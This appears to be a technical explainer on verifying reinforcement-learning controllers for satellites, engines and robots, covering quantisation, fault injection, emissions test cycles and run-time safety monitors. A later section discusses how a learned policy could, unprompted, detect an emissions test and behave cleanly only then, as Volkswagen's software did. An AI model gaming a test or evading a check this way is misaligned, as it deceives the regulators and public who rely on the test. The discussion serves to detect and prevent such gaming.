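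With the policy on the board, the simulated satellite reached its target rotation on all three axes, much as it had in pure simulation. The Z axis kept oscillating slowly, within 0.05 radians per second of its target. The group considers this oscillation negligible, although 0.05 radians per second is half the target rate.

### Rounding, quantisation and the order of operations

Training programs commonly store a network's numbers in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. For weights between −1 and 1, the conversion could be

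q = round(w / s), stored weight = q × s, with s = 1/127 ≈ 0.008

where q is a whole number from −127 to 127. Each weight is then off by at most half a step, or 0.004. In a layer that adds up 400 inputs of size 1, these errors could reach 1.6 in the worst case. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and typically leave an error of about 0.05.

Errors of this size can matter when a network chooses between separate actions. Suppose a much smaller satellite network has two inputs, 0.8 and 0.5, and runs a coil for either 200 or 500 milliseconds, whichever scores higher. For simplicity, the conversion in this example rounds each weight to the nearest tenth.

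| Action | Trained network | Converted network |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.571 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| 500 ms | 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.566 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

Neither score moved by more than 0.034, but the converted network runs the coil two and a half times as long. 8-bit weights are rounded in finer steps, so the choice would change only when the scores were closer together than these. The EGR policy outputs a continuous valve speed, so a similar rounding error would shift its command slightly instead of replacing it with a different one.

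Two programs can give different results even if they use the same number format. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the next whole number. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 16,777,218. A compiler may reorder a long sum to make it faster, and some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the controller's choice between two nearly equal options or invalidate a mathematical proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

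Accelerators, which are chips or circuits built for the matrix multiplications in neural networks, add further conversion steps. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) describe one that multiplies 8-bit inputs and weights, adds up the products as 32-bit integers and cuts the result back to 8 bits. Its existing compiler transformed the network in so many ways that engineers could hardly trace the output back to the original. The group, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wrote a replacement that saves an intermediate result after each step and fixes the schedule of operations in advance, which makes execution time more predictable. They demonstrated it on a small image-recognition network in simulators, not on a controller.

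### Back-to-back testing and semantics preservation

Back-to-back testing feeds the same inputs to the trained network and to the converted program, then checks whether the difference between their outputs is within a tolerance set in advance. Good test inputs include states recorded in simulation, the extremes of each sensor's range, and states in which two actions score almost equally, where conversion is most likely to change the decision.

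Developers can also let each version control its own copy of the simulated plant. This is closer to real use, but the results are harder to interpret. One different action changes the next state, so the two runs can diverge even if both versions control the plant well. Feedback can also hide a conversion error, just as it can hide an error in a plant model. Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues compared their satellite runs this way and found similar rotation rates, but they do not report how often the board and the trained network chose different actions from the same inputs.

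Someone also has to decide how much the deployed network may differ from the trained one. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, proposes a method for aircraft. It builds on draft European guidance for machine learning in aviation, which so far covers only the less critical classes of failure. Under the paper's definition, a deployed network preserves the semantics of the trained one if it meets every accuracy requirement that the trained network met, even if their outputs are not identical.

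For each requirement, engineers reserve part of the permitted error for the conversion:

if M(trained) ≤ R − g and |trained output − deployed output| ≤ ε, then M(deployed) ≤ R

Here M is a measure of error, R its limit, g the reserve, and ε the largest output difference that the reserve can absorb. One network the group tested estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error was 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, which leaves about 0.45 for the conversion. The network also had to account for at least 83 percent of the variation in the true weights. It accounted for 84.1 percent, which left room for a difference of only 0.008. The strictest requirement sets the tolerance, so the group tested each converted version against 0.008 on 4,288 samples.

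| Number format | Largest difference from trained network | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

Only the first row comes from the embedded processor. The group ran the reduced formats on a server. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 assigns more of them to the range of numbers it can represent and fewer to precision. In a second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, the 16-bit integer format produced an error five times as large, so developers have to repeat the check for each network.

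Valot and colleagues also distinguish four levels of detail in describing a network's behaviour. A purely mathematical description does not specify the arithmetic. The next level adds the number format and what happens on overflow, for example when 1 is added to an 8-bit integer at its maximum of 127. The third level also specifies the order of every operation and the approximations used for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. The fourth adds the compiler's choices and the hardware's rounding, so the deployed program matches the trained network bit for bit. Each level reduces the possible differences between the two but takes more work. The group calls exact replication a hard constraint and offers the error reserve as an alternative.

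The method needs some adaptation for RL. The draft guidance addresses supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct answer, such as a helicopter's true weight. RL provides no such answer for each state. Developers would have to start from a requirement on the whole run, such as the time a satellite may take to stop tumbling, and work out how much each action may deviate without violating that requirement. For networks that choose between categories, Valot and colleagues shift the scores by increasing amounts and record how accuracy falls. The same procedure could measure how often the satellite policy's choice of coil settings would change.

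The error stayed below 0.008 on the 4,288 sampled inputs, but this also does not prove that it does so on every other input. The group names a sound proof of the threshold as future work.

### Fault injection

Engineers use fault injection to test how the program behaves when the hardware fails, which matching outputs on healthy hardware do not show. They cause failures deliberately and observe the effect. For example, they can freeze a sensor at its last reading, discard messages on the data bus, hold back the controller's output or flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a HIL rig for automated driving that delays sensor data, treats data that arrive too late as lost, misaligns simulated sensors and flips bits in the processors while the simulated car is driving.

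Tests of lost sensor data can target the safeguards as well as the policy. *MDRC* (2026) presents a program that reconstructs missing traffic measurements before the data reach a traffic-signal policy. To test the reconstruction, the researchers removed half the sensor channels from data recorded at a real junction. On a separate HIL set-up with a commercial signal controller, the complete chain took about 38 milliseconds of a one-second control interval. Such a safeguard also takes processing time, so developers have to include it in the timing analysis.

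Radiation, electrical noise and voltage problems can all flip bits. Attackers can also cause hardware faults deliberately, and *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) examines this threat for Q-learning, an RL algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit changes. In one example from *Machine Learning in Space* (2024), flipping a single bit in the exponent of a floating-point number turns 12.38 into about 53 billion, though most single flips in the same experiments had a negligible effect. A single flip in an 8-bit integer can change the value by at most 128 steps, so quantisation limits the damage but adds rounding error.

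Testing every possible flip is rarely practical. The satellite network would contain about 7.1 million bits in 32-bit form, and each flip would need a simulated run of several hours of flight. Engineers instead draw a random sample. To estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, they need at most

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600 flips

*TreeFI* (2026) describes a more efficient version that concentrates the sample on ranges of values where bit flips matter most. It considers only faults that flip a single bit. The confidence figure therefore accounts for sampling error among single-bit faults, but not for the possibility that real faults differ from these.

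A fault in a policy can also affect decisions long after it occurs. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, injected faults into 8-bit policies that steer through a simulated grid. A fault that corrupted a single decision hardly affected the success rate, because later decisions could make up for it. Faults that stayed in memory did far more harm. Bits stuck at 1 were worse than bits stuck at 0 because the stored weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so a stuck 1 was more likely to change a stored bit.

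A walking robot is less able to recover from faults. In *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators*, Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues (2024) placed a Google Coral Edge TPU, a small 8-bit accelerator, in a neutron beam while it ran policies for four simulated robots. The simulator ran on another computer outside the beam. In about 62 hours of testing, the accelerator received as many neutrons as it would in more than five million years at ground level.

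The highest rate was 176 errors per billion hours of operation, for a simulated two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah. Of these, 62 were crashes, which a watchdog timer can detect, and 114 were silent errors, in which the chip returned a wrong result without warning. Bodmann and colleagues compare the total with a limit of 10 per billion hours, which they take from the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. The rate is low for a single chip, but a fleet of a million chips, each running for an hour a day, would have an error about every six days.

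The group then tracked how silent errors affected the robots. Among runs in which an error had occurred, 82.86 percent with a simulated humanoid and 81.82 percent with a simpler walker ended early, which the group interprets as a fall. The humanoid figure could come from as few as 35 runs, 29 of which ended early, so the true share could differ by ten points or more. Half-Cheetah always finished, though usually with a wrong speed or position. It cannot fall sideways in its simulation, and the paper's conclusion mistakenly lists it among the robots that fell.

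The robots often fell well after the first wrong output, so a fault-injection test has to continue long after the fault. The results may differ from those of the grid experiments because a walker has to keep its balance at every step. Lasting faults may also explain the difference, since the weights stayed on the accelerator throughout each run and a flipped weight could have corrupted every later decision. The experiment did not separate lasting faults from momentary ones.

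### Isolating the network on one chip

If developers cannot rule out late or wrong outputs, they can limit what those outputs affect. They can run the network and the safety functions on separate computers, but this adds weight and takes more space and power. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) put both on a single chip and divided it with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs directly on the hardware. Each part has its own processor cores and memory. The hypervisor also limits how much one part can slow the other down through shared resources such as the memory bus.

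The network runs under Linux in the part the group treats as untrustworthy. The other part contains a simple backup controller and a run-time monitor, which checks the system and switches to the backup when necessary. In the group's first test system, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, the second part also runs a real-time operating system and controls all the sensors and the motor. The network can only send it a proposed command through a fixed channel in memory.

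With this arrangement, developers have to prove a WCET for the monitor and the backup controller, but not for Linux or the network. The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, and in 10,000 measurements the full path from the safe part to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. These measurements would be weak evidence that the path always meets the deadline, because the margin is under 1 percent and 10,000 cycles cover only 40 seconds of operation. But the monitor also checks whether a fresh command has arrived and switches to the backup if not, a precaution that researchers have also used on an engine test bench. The individual steps of the monitor and the backup controller took less than 4 microseconds each.

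The group's second system was a small rover that an RL policy drove along a corridor. To imitate an attack on the Linux part, the researchers doubled the policy's speed commands. The safe part limited the speed near walls, and the rover completed the course without a collision. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe part triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

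Isolation does not protect the policy and the monitor against all faults in the components they share. A failed power supply or a fault in the hypervisor could disable both. On the rover, both relied on the same laser scanner for distances, so a scanner that overstated the distance to a wall would mislead both. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

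### Faithful copies of flawed policies

Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues trained several satellite policies before the one they loaded onto the board. In simulation, an earlier network of the same size slowed the satellite's tumbling but could not hold the Z axis near its target rate after about 10,000 seconds. If they had converted that policy, it would have met the same deadline, and a correct conversion would have matched the trained network on the test inputs, even though the satellite would have drifted off target. Processor tests show that the deployed program behaves like the trained policy on the inputs tried, but other evidence is needed to show that the policy is safe.

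There is still little evidence to support that case for the final satellite policy. The group evaluated the policy in simulation from the same initial spin and orientation used in training. The published errors cover rotation rates but not the direction of the spin axis, which must stay perpendicular to the orbital plane to keep temperatures even and the antenna visible from the ground. The group had yet to test the policy with real sensors and coils.

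## Standard test cycles: what passing one shows

After confirming that the embedded program matches the trained policy, a developer needs to find out how well the policy runs the engine. Car makers and regulators usually measure this on a standard test cycle, a fixed and published profile of speed against time. A driver follows the profile on a chassis dynamometer while instruments measure the exhaust. On a HIL rig, a simulated driver follows the same profile in a simulated car.

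Because the profile never changes, a laboratory can repeat a test and get nearly the same result. An engineer who alters the controller and measures 5 percent less NOx can rule out traffic or a different driving style as the cause. Engineers can also compare different cars, and lawmakers can set limits on the results. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), which sets the Euro 7 standard, allows a diesel car 80 milligrams of NOx and 4.5 milligrams of particulate matter per kilometre. In the laboratory these limits apply to the average over the cycle, so a car can emit far more than 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre during one acceleration and still pass.

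### The WLTC

The cycle for cars in Europe is the WLTC, which replaced the gentler New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) between 2017 and 2019. The WLTC has several versions for different ratios of engine power to weight. Nearly all modern cars fall into the class with the highest ratio, whose version has four phases.

| Phase | Duration | Distance | Top speed | Average speed, with stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
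| Low | 589 s | 3.1 km | 56.5 km/h | 18.9 km/h |
| Medium | 433 s | 4.8 km | 76.6 km/h | 39.4 km/h |
| High | 455 s | 7.2 km | 97.4 km/h | 56.5 km/h |
| Extra high | 323 s | 8.3 km | 131.3 km/h | 91.7 km/h |
| Whole cycle | 1,800 s | 23.3 km | 131.3 km/h | 46.5 km/h |

The WLTC profile contains no hills. The main laboratory test takes place at 23 °C, so it reveals little about freezing or very hot weather. The hardest acceleration is 1.67 metres per second squared, at which a car would need about 17 seconds to reach 100 km/h. Many ordinary cars can reach that speed in ten seconds, and drivers often accelerate that hard when joining a motorway. The engine therefore spends little of the test near full load, where a wrong air or boost command can do the most damage.

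A pass shows that one car, following one profile at one temperature, stayed below the limit on average. To extend the claim to other drives, engineers need an argument about how the controller behaves between and beyond the tested conditions. They have to find out what a learned controller has learned before they can make that argument, whereas for a conventional controller they can base it partly on the calibration they wrote.

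### Tuning a production table on part of the cycle

Kampmeier and colleagues trained and evaluated a policy on the same segment of the WLTC. They wanted to tune the table that sets the target amount of fresh air entering a cylinder on each stroke. The ECU looks up this target from the engine speed and the amount of injected fuel, then adjusts the EGR valves, throttle and turbocharger to reach it. A lower target means more recirculated exhaust, which reduces NOx but usually increases soot.

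The rig combined a production ECU with a simulated 1,590-kilogram car, which had a two-litre diesel engine and an eight-speed automatic gearbox. The group started from a poor version of the table and used the manufacturer's own calibration as the reference. During training, the target was

air target = table(speed, fuel) + correction(speed, fuel)

where the policy supplied the correction. The reward penalised NOx, soot and any deviation from the intended boost pressure. It contained no penalty for stalling, because the group considered a stall unlikely with such small corrections.

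The segment lasted 430.9 seconds, about a quarter of the WLTC, at an average of 37.6 km/h. The engine ran mostly at low to medium load, where EGR matters most. Training ran in five rounds. After a round, the group added the best policy's corrections to the table and trained a new policy on top of the updated table. The average reward settled near −840 in the first round and rose to about −620 over the next two. The reward fluctuated in the last two rounds, and the group stopped when the policy's choices became more random again.

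The training covered 295 hours of simulated driving, plus 116 hours of computation. Those simulated hours were 2,463 runs of the same seven-minute drive, which included no steep hills or motorways. Repeated runs of one drive are not independent samples of driving, so the number of hours is weak evidence of reliability.

The best policy scored −570.6, under 1 percent better than the manufacturer's calibration at −574.9, with less NOx but slightly more soot. That score came from the policy's best run, and picking the highest of many fluctuating scores favours lucky runs, so the gap is weak evidence that the policy is better. The group gives no score for the final table, which is the part a manufacturer would install, and describes it as level with the reference and not necessarily superior.

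Neither score shows whether the car would meet legal emissions limits. Under the policy, the engine emitted 1.05 grams of NOx and 0.345 grams of soot over the segment of about 4.5 kilometres, or roughly 233 and 77 milligrams per kilometre. These figures are for exhaust that has not yet passed through the catalyst and particle filter. If the whole cycle resembled the segment, the exhaust treatment would have to remove about two-thirds of the NOx and 94 percent of the soot to meet the Euro 7 limits.

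The totals also don't show that the timing of emissions changed. The policy commanded much less air than the reference while the car coasted or the engine injected little fuel, and slightly more during acceleration. Its NOx peaks were higher than the reference's, but lower emissions during the rest of the segment outweighed them.

Kampmeier and colleagues had calibrated their engine and vehicle models with measurements that included a WLTC run on a roller test bench. They therefore used the same cycle to help fit the plant model, to train the controller and to run the final test. None of these steps would reveal inaccuracies in the model under conditions that the WLTC leaves out.

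### How a policy becomes a table

The policy has the same two inputs as the table, so the group could add its mean correction at each grid point to the stored value. Between grid points, the ECU interpolates as before, so the conversion loses some precision. Suppose the policy's corrections are −30 milligrams of air at 1,500 revolutions per minute and −10 at 2,000. At 1,750, the table would apply −20, even if the policy's own correction there was −26.

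The conversion brings several benefits for assurance:

- The car needs no neural network, so the questions of execution time and number format that arise with a network on an embedded processor disappear. The ECU already runs the lookup code.
- A reviewer can subtract the old table from the new one, look for sudden jumps between neighbouring cells and reject individual values.
- The ECU's existing corrections for temperature, air pressure and acceleration still apply to the target.
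- The table depends on speed and fuel alone, so the reviewer knows that no other signal can change its output.

Being able to read a value doesn't show that it is correct, though. An engineer can see that a cell specifies 20 percent less air, but still needs a measurement or a trustworthy model to know how much soot a worn engine would produce at that operating point.

The small corrections limit how far a policy can move the target within one round, but the changes can add up because each round starts from the table the last one produced. After four rounds, air targets in the part-load region had fallen to 60 percent of their starting values. To bound the total change, a developer has to set a separate limit on the final table.

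The method also depends on having few inputs. The EGR policy of Picerno and colleagues has thirteen, so a table with ten grid points for each input would have ten trillion cells. For conventional controllers without tables, such as PID controllers, Kampmeier and colleagues suggest using an optimiser to search for the parameters that best reproduce the policy's behaviour, but they warn that such a controller may not be able to reproduce it fully.

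In the final table, cells that the engine often used during training changed considerably, while those it rarely or never used stayed almost the same. This is plausible because the RL algorithm learns only from recorded states, so no reward pushes the correction up or down at an operating point that never occurs. If the network's corrections start near zero, they may stay near zero at those points. This isn't guaranteed, because all operating points share the network's weights, and an update for one can shift the output at another. The engineer therefore has to check the unvisited cells, which is easy to do in a table.

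Leaving those cells alone is safer than filling them with guesses, but it means that training did not improve them, and in this experiment they still hold values from the poor starting table. A manufacturer would presumably start from a sound calibration, so the unvisited cells would keep the engineers' values. The boundary between changed and unchanged cells deserves particular attention because a steep step there could make the air target jump as the driver accelerates. Kampmeier and colleagues found the table's structure and gradients largely intact and suggest that it could run in a prototype vehicle.

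### Overfitting to the cycle

A policy overfits when it exploits features of its training drives that other drives do not share. It can do this without memorising the speed profile, because a test cycle sets how much time the engine spends at each operating point, and training weights every trade-off by that time.

The NOx peaks in the Aachen study show how this could happen. Suppose that a policy emits 1 milligram per second more than the reference during acceleration and 0.5 milligrams less the rest of the time. On a cycle that accelerates for a quarter of its duration, the average difference is

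0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125 mg/s

and the policy appears cleaner. On a hilly commute with hard acceleration half the time, the difference is

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 mg/s

and the same policy is dirtier. The figures are invented, but the policy's pattern of higher peaks and lower emissions elsewhere is the one the group observed. The other 1,369 seconds of the WLTC would have provided a simple first check, since the policy had not trained on them.

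Researchers have run such checks for energy management in hybrid cars, where the controller decides how much power to draw from the engine and how much from the battery. *Towards Optimal Energy Management Strategy for Hybrid Electric Vehicle with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes policies for two simulated hybrids. After ten training runs on the WLTC, the policy for a BMW i3 with a petrol range extender used 2.92 kilowatt-hours on that cycle, compared with 3.07 for a rule-based strategy. On four other cycles, both policies kept to the required speed on the American city and highway cycles, UDDS and HWFET, but not on the NEDC or on US06, an American cycle with high speeds and aggressive acceleration.

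Failure on US06 is unsurprising, because it demands more power than the training cycle, the WLTC. The NEDC is gentler than the WLTC, so something other than power demand must have caused the failure there. A car that falls behind the required speed also tends to use less energy, so comparing energy use alone could have made the failures look like savings.

*Mixed-Integer Optimal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports better results. The researchers trained a policy on CHTC-LT, a Chinese cycle for commercial vehicles, and tested it on three others: JE05, HD-UDDS and WHVC. Its running cost came within an average of 5.26 percent of that of dynamic programming, which calculates the best possible control from full knowledge of the drive in advance. This is a good result because no controller on the road has that knowledge. However, all the RL algorithms in the comparison violated operating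 constraints more often on the new cycles, which the researchers attribute mainly to the difficulty of enforcing hard limits during RL training.

For a safety argument, limit violations matter more than the average score. Developers should therefore hold back some cycles from training, include drives harder and gentler than those in the training set, and report violations separately from the score. They also have to leave the held-back cycles unused until the end, because if they adjust the reward after every disappointing result, those cycles gradually become part of the training.

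### The Volkswagen case

Overfitting to a test can happen without anyone intending it, but Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised an emissions test. The software kept NOx low during the test and cut back the car's emission controls in ordinary driving. The company installed it in 11 million cars and was fined $2.8 billion in 2017, according to Cybersecurity Ventures' *AI will become better than humans at hacking*.

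A dynamometer test is easy to recognise because, for example, the car follows a published speed profile while the steering wheel stays straight. US regulators found that the software detected the test from steering position, speed, running time and air pressure. Repeating the laboratory test could not have exposed the software, because every repeat would have triggered the clean mode.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable exhaust analysers to diesel cars and driving them through Californian cities, along motorways and up hills. Two Volkswagen models that met the NOx limit on the dynamometer exceeded it on the road by factors of roughly 5 to 35. They did not need access to the software or any theory of how it detected a test. Their results, published in 2014, led regulators to question the company, which admitted the deception in September 2015.

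### Could a policy learn to do this unasked?

In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that a learning system could come to behave differently during emissions tests, as Volkswagen's software did, without being told to cheat. Engineers told to maximise performance and pass the test would know that this was cheating, but a learning system would not understand the test's purpose. Unless its designers specify that it must behave the same way during a test, it might cheat because doing so earns the best score, and this may go unnoticed if nobody can interpret the system. Designers can rule out this trick now that they know about it, but Schneier expects others that they have not anticipated.

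He also says the system needs a formal description of its environment, a goal and feedback on its progress, which is why most of his examples come from simulations. He considers the ambiguity of the real world a defence for now. An engine rig offers little of that protection, because it reduces the engine, the drive and the goal to numbers.

Whether a policy would learn to cheat depends on its reward and its inputs. Suppose that at each operating point, training favours the action a with the highest value of

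B(a) − p × λ × N(a)

where B is the benefit in power or fuel economy, N the NOx emissions, λ the penalty per gram, and p the share of training time at that operating point during which the reward counts emissions. Suppose that closing the EGR valve a little gains 2 points of performance and costs 4 points in NOx penalties. If emissions always count, p is 1 and closing the valve loses 2 points overall. If they count only in test drives, closing the valve pays wherever test drives make up less than half of the training time.

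An input that distinguishes the test from normal driving makes the problem much worse. A policy that receives the steering angle can respond differently at the same engine speed and load. If the steering wheel stays straight for minutes, the car is probably on a test and p is close to 1, while on a winding road p is close to 0. The best-scoring policy would then run the engine cleanly in the first case and powerfully in the second, as the Volkswagen software did. Outside temperature, time since starting, or some wheels standing still while the others turn could serve the same purpose.

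A developer could create such a reward by accident. Laboratories measure emissions with expensive instruments, while any car can record its fuel use on the road. If a team trained on both laboratory and road data and included the emissions term only where it had emissions measurements, the reward would depend on NOx only in the laboratory.

Kampmeier and colleagues' policy would have gained nothing by detecting a test, because its reward penalised NOx and soot throughout every drive. It also had no way to detect one, because its inputs were engine speed and injected fuel. Schneier's point about uninterpretable systems does not apply to their final table, since an engineer can read all of it, but it does apply to a network with dozens of inputs.

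Even a table whose only inputs are engine speed and load could have a similar effect without detecting the test. It could hold low-emission settings at operating points that occur on the WLTC and high-emission settings at full load, which the test rarely reaches. This would happen if training included fast driving but counted emissions only on the test cycle. An inspector searching for test-detection code would find none, because speed and load alone would distinguish the test from road driving.

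Developers can look for both problems before deployment. On a HIL rig, they can run the same drive twice, changing only a signal that should not matter, such as the steering angle, and compare the valve commands. This takes little extra work because the rig already generates the signals. To find settings that are clean only within the cycle, they can measure emissions at operating points outside it, which requires a real engine or an engine model that is valid at those points. The paired runs reveal dependence only on signals that someone thought to vary. Road measurements do not have this limitation, as the Volkswagen case showed.

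### Road tests, monitoring and Euro 7

European Union law now covers the outcome Schneier describes. The Euro 7 regulation bans any "manipulation strategy", which it defines as one that makes a car appear compliant when tested although it does not comply in other driving. The definition does not mention intent, so as worded it would also cover a strategy that emerged from training without any engineer planning it.

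The detailed rules may be hard to apply to learned controllers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1707* (2025) distinguishes a base emission strategy, which is active across the range of speed and load, from an auxiliary one, which replaces or modifies it under specific conditions. An engineer who writes a cold-start mode can state when it switches on, but a network that adjusts its output continuously with coolant temperature has no such switch, so its developers would have to describe where its behaviour changes in another way.

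Under Euro 7, manufacturers must demonstrate emissions on the road as well as on the WLTC. In the road tests, a portable analyser measures the exhaust while traffic, route and weather vary, so a policy overfitted to one speed profile would be less likely to pass. Manufacturers must also sign a declaration that the results hold for all payloads and all the vehicle types concerned. Authorities can test cars already in service up to 160,000 kilometres or eight years, and then up to 200,000 kilometres or ten years against gas limits that are 20 percent higher. These in-service tests could reveal effects of ageing that the simulated engines in the Aachen studies leave out.

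Real-driving tests also cover a limited range of conditions. The regulation calls for normal driving and excludes "biased driving". In extended conditions, testers divide the measured emissions by a set factor before comparing them with the limit. Slides from the Council of the EU give the temperature range as −7 to 38 °C, so a policy could behave badly on colder days in an Alpine winter without failing a valid test.

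Randomised cycles would make a laboratory test harder to anticipate, but Euro 7 allows laboratory tests based on random real-driving cycles only for manufacturers that register fewer than 1,000 cars a year. For all others, the laboratory profile remains fixed and public. Developers can still randomise the drives on their own rigs, as Picerno and colleagues did with segments of the WLTC, but shuffling one cycle adds no driving from outside it.

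The larger change is on-board monitoring, which requires the car to calculate its average NOx emissions per kilometre after every trip. If the system estimates that the car would emit at least 2.5 times the limit in a road test (200 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car), it should switch to an error status and warn the driver. If the driver ignores the warning for too long, the system restricts use of the car until someone repairs it. Cars also send randomly selected trip data to the manufacturer, which passes it to the authorities in anonymous form.

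A car that emitted 190 milligrams per kilometre on every trip would stay below the error threshold, but the fleet data could still show that its type emits more than twice the limit. The European Commission allows the system to calculate NOx from sensors, a model or both, which is one weakness. If a manufacturer used the same engine model to train a policy and to monitor emissions, an error in the model could make the policy look clean both in training and on the road. An independent NOx sensor would provide much stronger evidence.

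These rules are only beginning to take effect. Euro 7 has applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026. The standard concentrates on brakes, tyres and batteries and does not tighten the rules on exhaust carbon emissions (Euronews, *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes*, 2026). Models approved under Euro 6 can remain on sale for another year. The last registration date for standard cars is 28 November 2027, according to AECC (2026), an association of companies that make emission-control technology. Manufacturers must submit their first monitoring data before the end of 2027, so authorities do not yet have fleet results for checking any controller, learned or conventional.

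Parts of the standard are also still in dispute. The Commission has proposed dropping the −7 °C laboratory test for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from petrol cars and relying on road tests. AECC reports that members of the European Parliament from across the political groups want to restore the limits but disagree on how strict they should be. Three committees adopted their position on the wider package on 4 November 2026, and the full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

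In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IX* (2026), one member state argues that Euro 6 emission limits should apply to laboratory cycles such as the WLTC and not to real driving, and that Euro 7 needs clarification on the same point. If lawmakers adopted that reading, a controller that kept emissions low on the WLTC could meet the limits whatever a portable analyser measured on the road.

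## Experiments on real machines under a safety monitor

A test cycle run on a simulated engine cannot expose an error in the engine model. Letting the policy control a real engine avoids this problem, because the pressures and temperatures are measured instead of calculated. However, exploration can break a real machine. In a robot, for example, random noise in the commands can cause jerky movements that damage the gearbox and actuators, according to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

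Researchers place a run-time monitor between the policy and the machine. The monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuators and replaces any that fail the check. *Machine Learning for the Control and Monitoring of Electric Machine Drives* (2021) describes a policy that learned to control the torque of a real motor drive in under ten minutes with a safeguard of this kind. Combustion engines are harder to protect because a single bad command can cause severe damage, and engineers often do not know in advance which commands are bad.

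### Training on a running engine

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (2025), Bedei, Koch and colleagues trained a policy directly on a research engine at RWTH Aachen University. They knew of no earlier work in which RL had controlled several continuous quantities on a real combustion engine.

The engine has a single half-litre cylinder and burns petrol and ethanol by homogeneous charge compression ignition (HCCI). It compresses air, fuel and hot gas from the previous cycle until the mixture ignites without a spark. HCCI is efficient and produces little NOx or soot, but it is hard to control because each combustion leaves behind some of the gas that heats the next mixture, so one poor cycle can upset the following one. The pressure can rise fast enough to damage the engine if the mixture burns too violently, and the engine misfires and may shut down if the mixture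 fails to burn.

Before each cycle, the policy chose how long to inject each fuel and how long to keep the valves closed to trap hot gas. Its eight inputs described the last combustion and the previous and current load targets. The reward penalised load errors, fluctuating combustion, excessive pressure rise, commands outside the safe range and low efficiency, with the largest weights on safety. The group used LExCI with DDPG. DDPG had learned more slowly than PPO in the EGR simulations, but it can reuse recorded data.

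### How the monitor works

The monitor is designed to prevent cycles in which the pressure rises by more than 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation, and cycles in which the load falls more than 0.3 bar below its target, which suggests a misfire. The load is measured as the indicated mean effective pressure, the average pressure that would do the same work on the piston over a cycle.

The group set up and used the monitor in four steps:

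1. **Map the limits.** Before training, a measurement program starts from commands known to be safe for the current load. It moves away from them in small steps, along fixed directions such as "more petrol and less trapped gas". When a cycle crosses a limit, the program records the distance and turns back. Combustion varies from cycle to cycle, so the program averages repeated results and counts how many went into each average. It keeps separate maps for different states of the previous combustion.
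2. **Interpolate.** During training, the monitor finds the mapped directions closest to the policy's command and calculates a weighted average of their limits. Closer directions and those with more measurements count for more.
3. **Replace.** If the command lies beyond the resulting limit, the monitor moves it back towards the safe starting point until it reaches the limit.
4. **Penalise.** The reward falls with the distance between the original command and the limit, which teaches the policy to stay inside.

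The mapping took 68,000 combustion cycles, or about an hour and a half of running at 1,500 revolutions per minute. It had to include some violations, because the program can locate a limit only by crossing it, but the small steps keep these violations from becoming severe.

The permitted distance from the starting point is

R_safe = 0.15 + w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

where each R is the mapped limit in one direction and each w its weight. The weights add up to 1, and a distance of 1 along a single command corresponds to the end of its range. Suppose the closest direction has a limit of 0.60 and a weight of 0.8, and the next has a limit of 0.50 and a weight of 0.2. The average is 0.58 and the permitted distance 0.73. If the policy asks for a command at distance 1, the monitor reduces all three changes from the starting point by 27 percent.

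Bedei and colleagues added the 0.15 as a tolerance because they consider the mapped limits conservative and wanted the policy to learn from small violations. The tolerance extends the limit by about a quarter in the example, but by half where the mapped limit is only 0.30, so the relative allowance is greatest where the engine has the least room for error. The group found the value by trial and error on this engine, and another engine might need a different one.

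### What the policy learned

The published example of the monitor's corrections covers one class of cycles at a load of 3 bar. After 2,000 training cycles, 88.5 percent of the policy's commands in this class fell outside the permitted range, and the monitor had to correct them. As the policy learned to avoid unsafe commands, that share fell to 53.2 percent after 12,500 cycles and 12.9 percent after 27,000.

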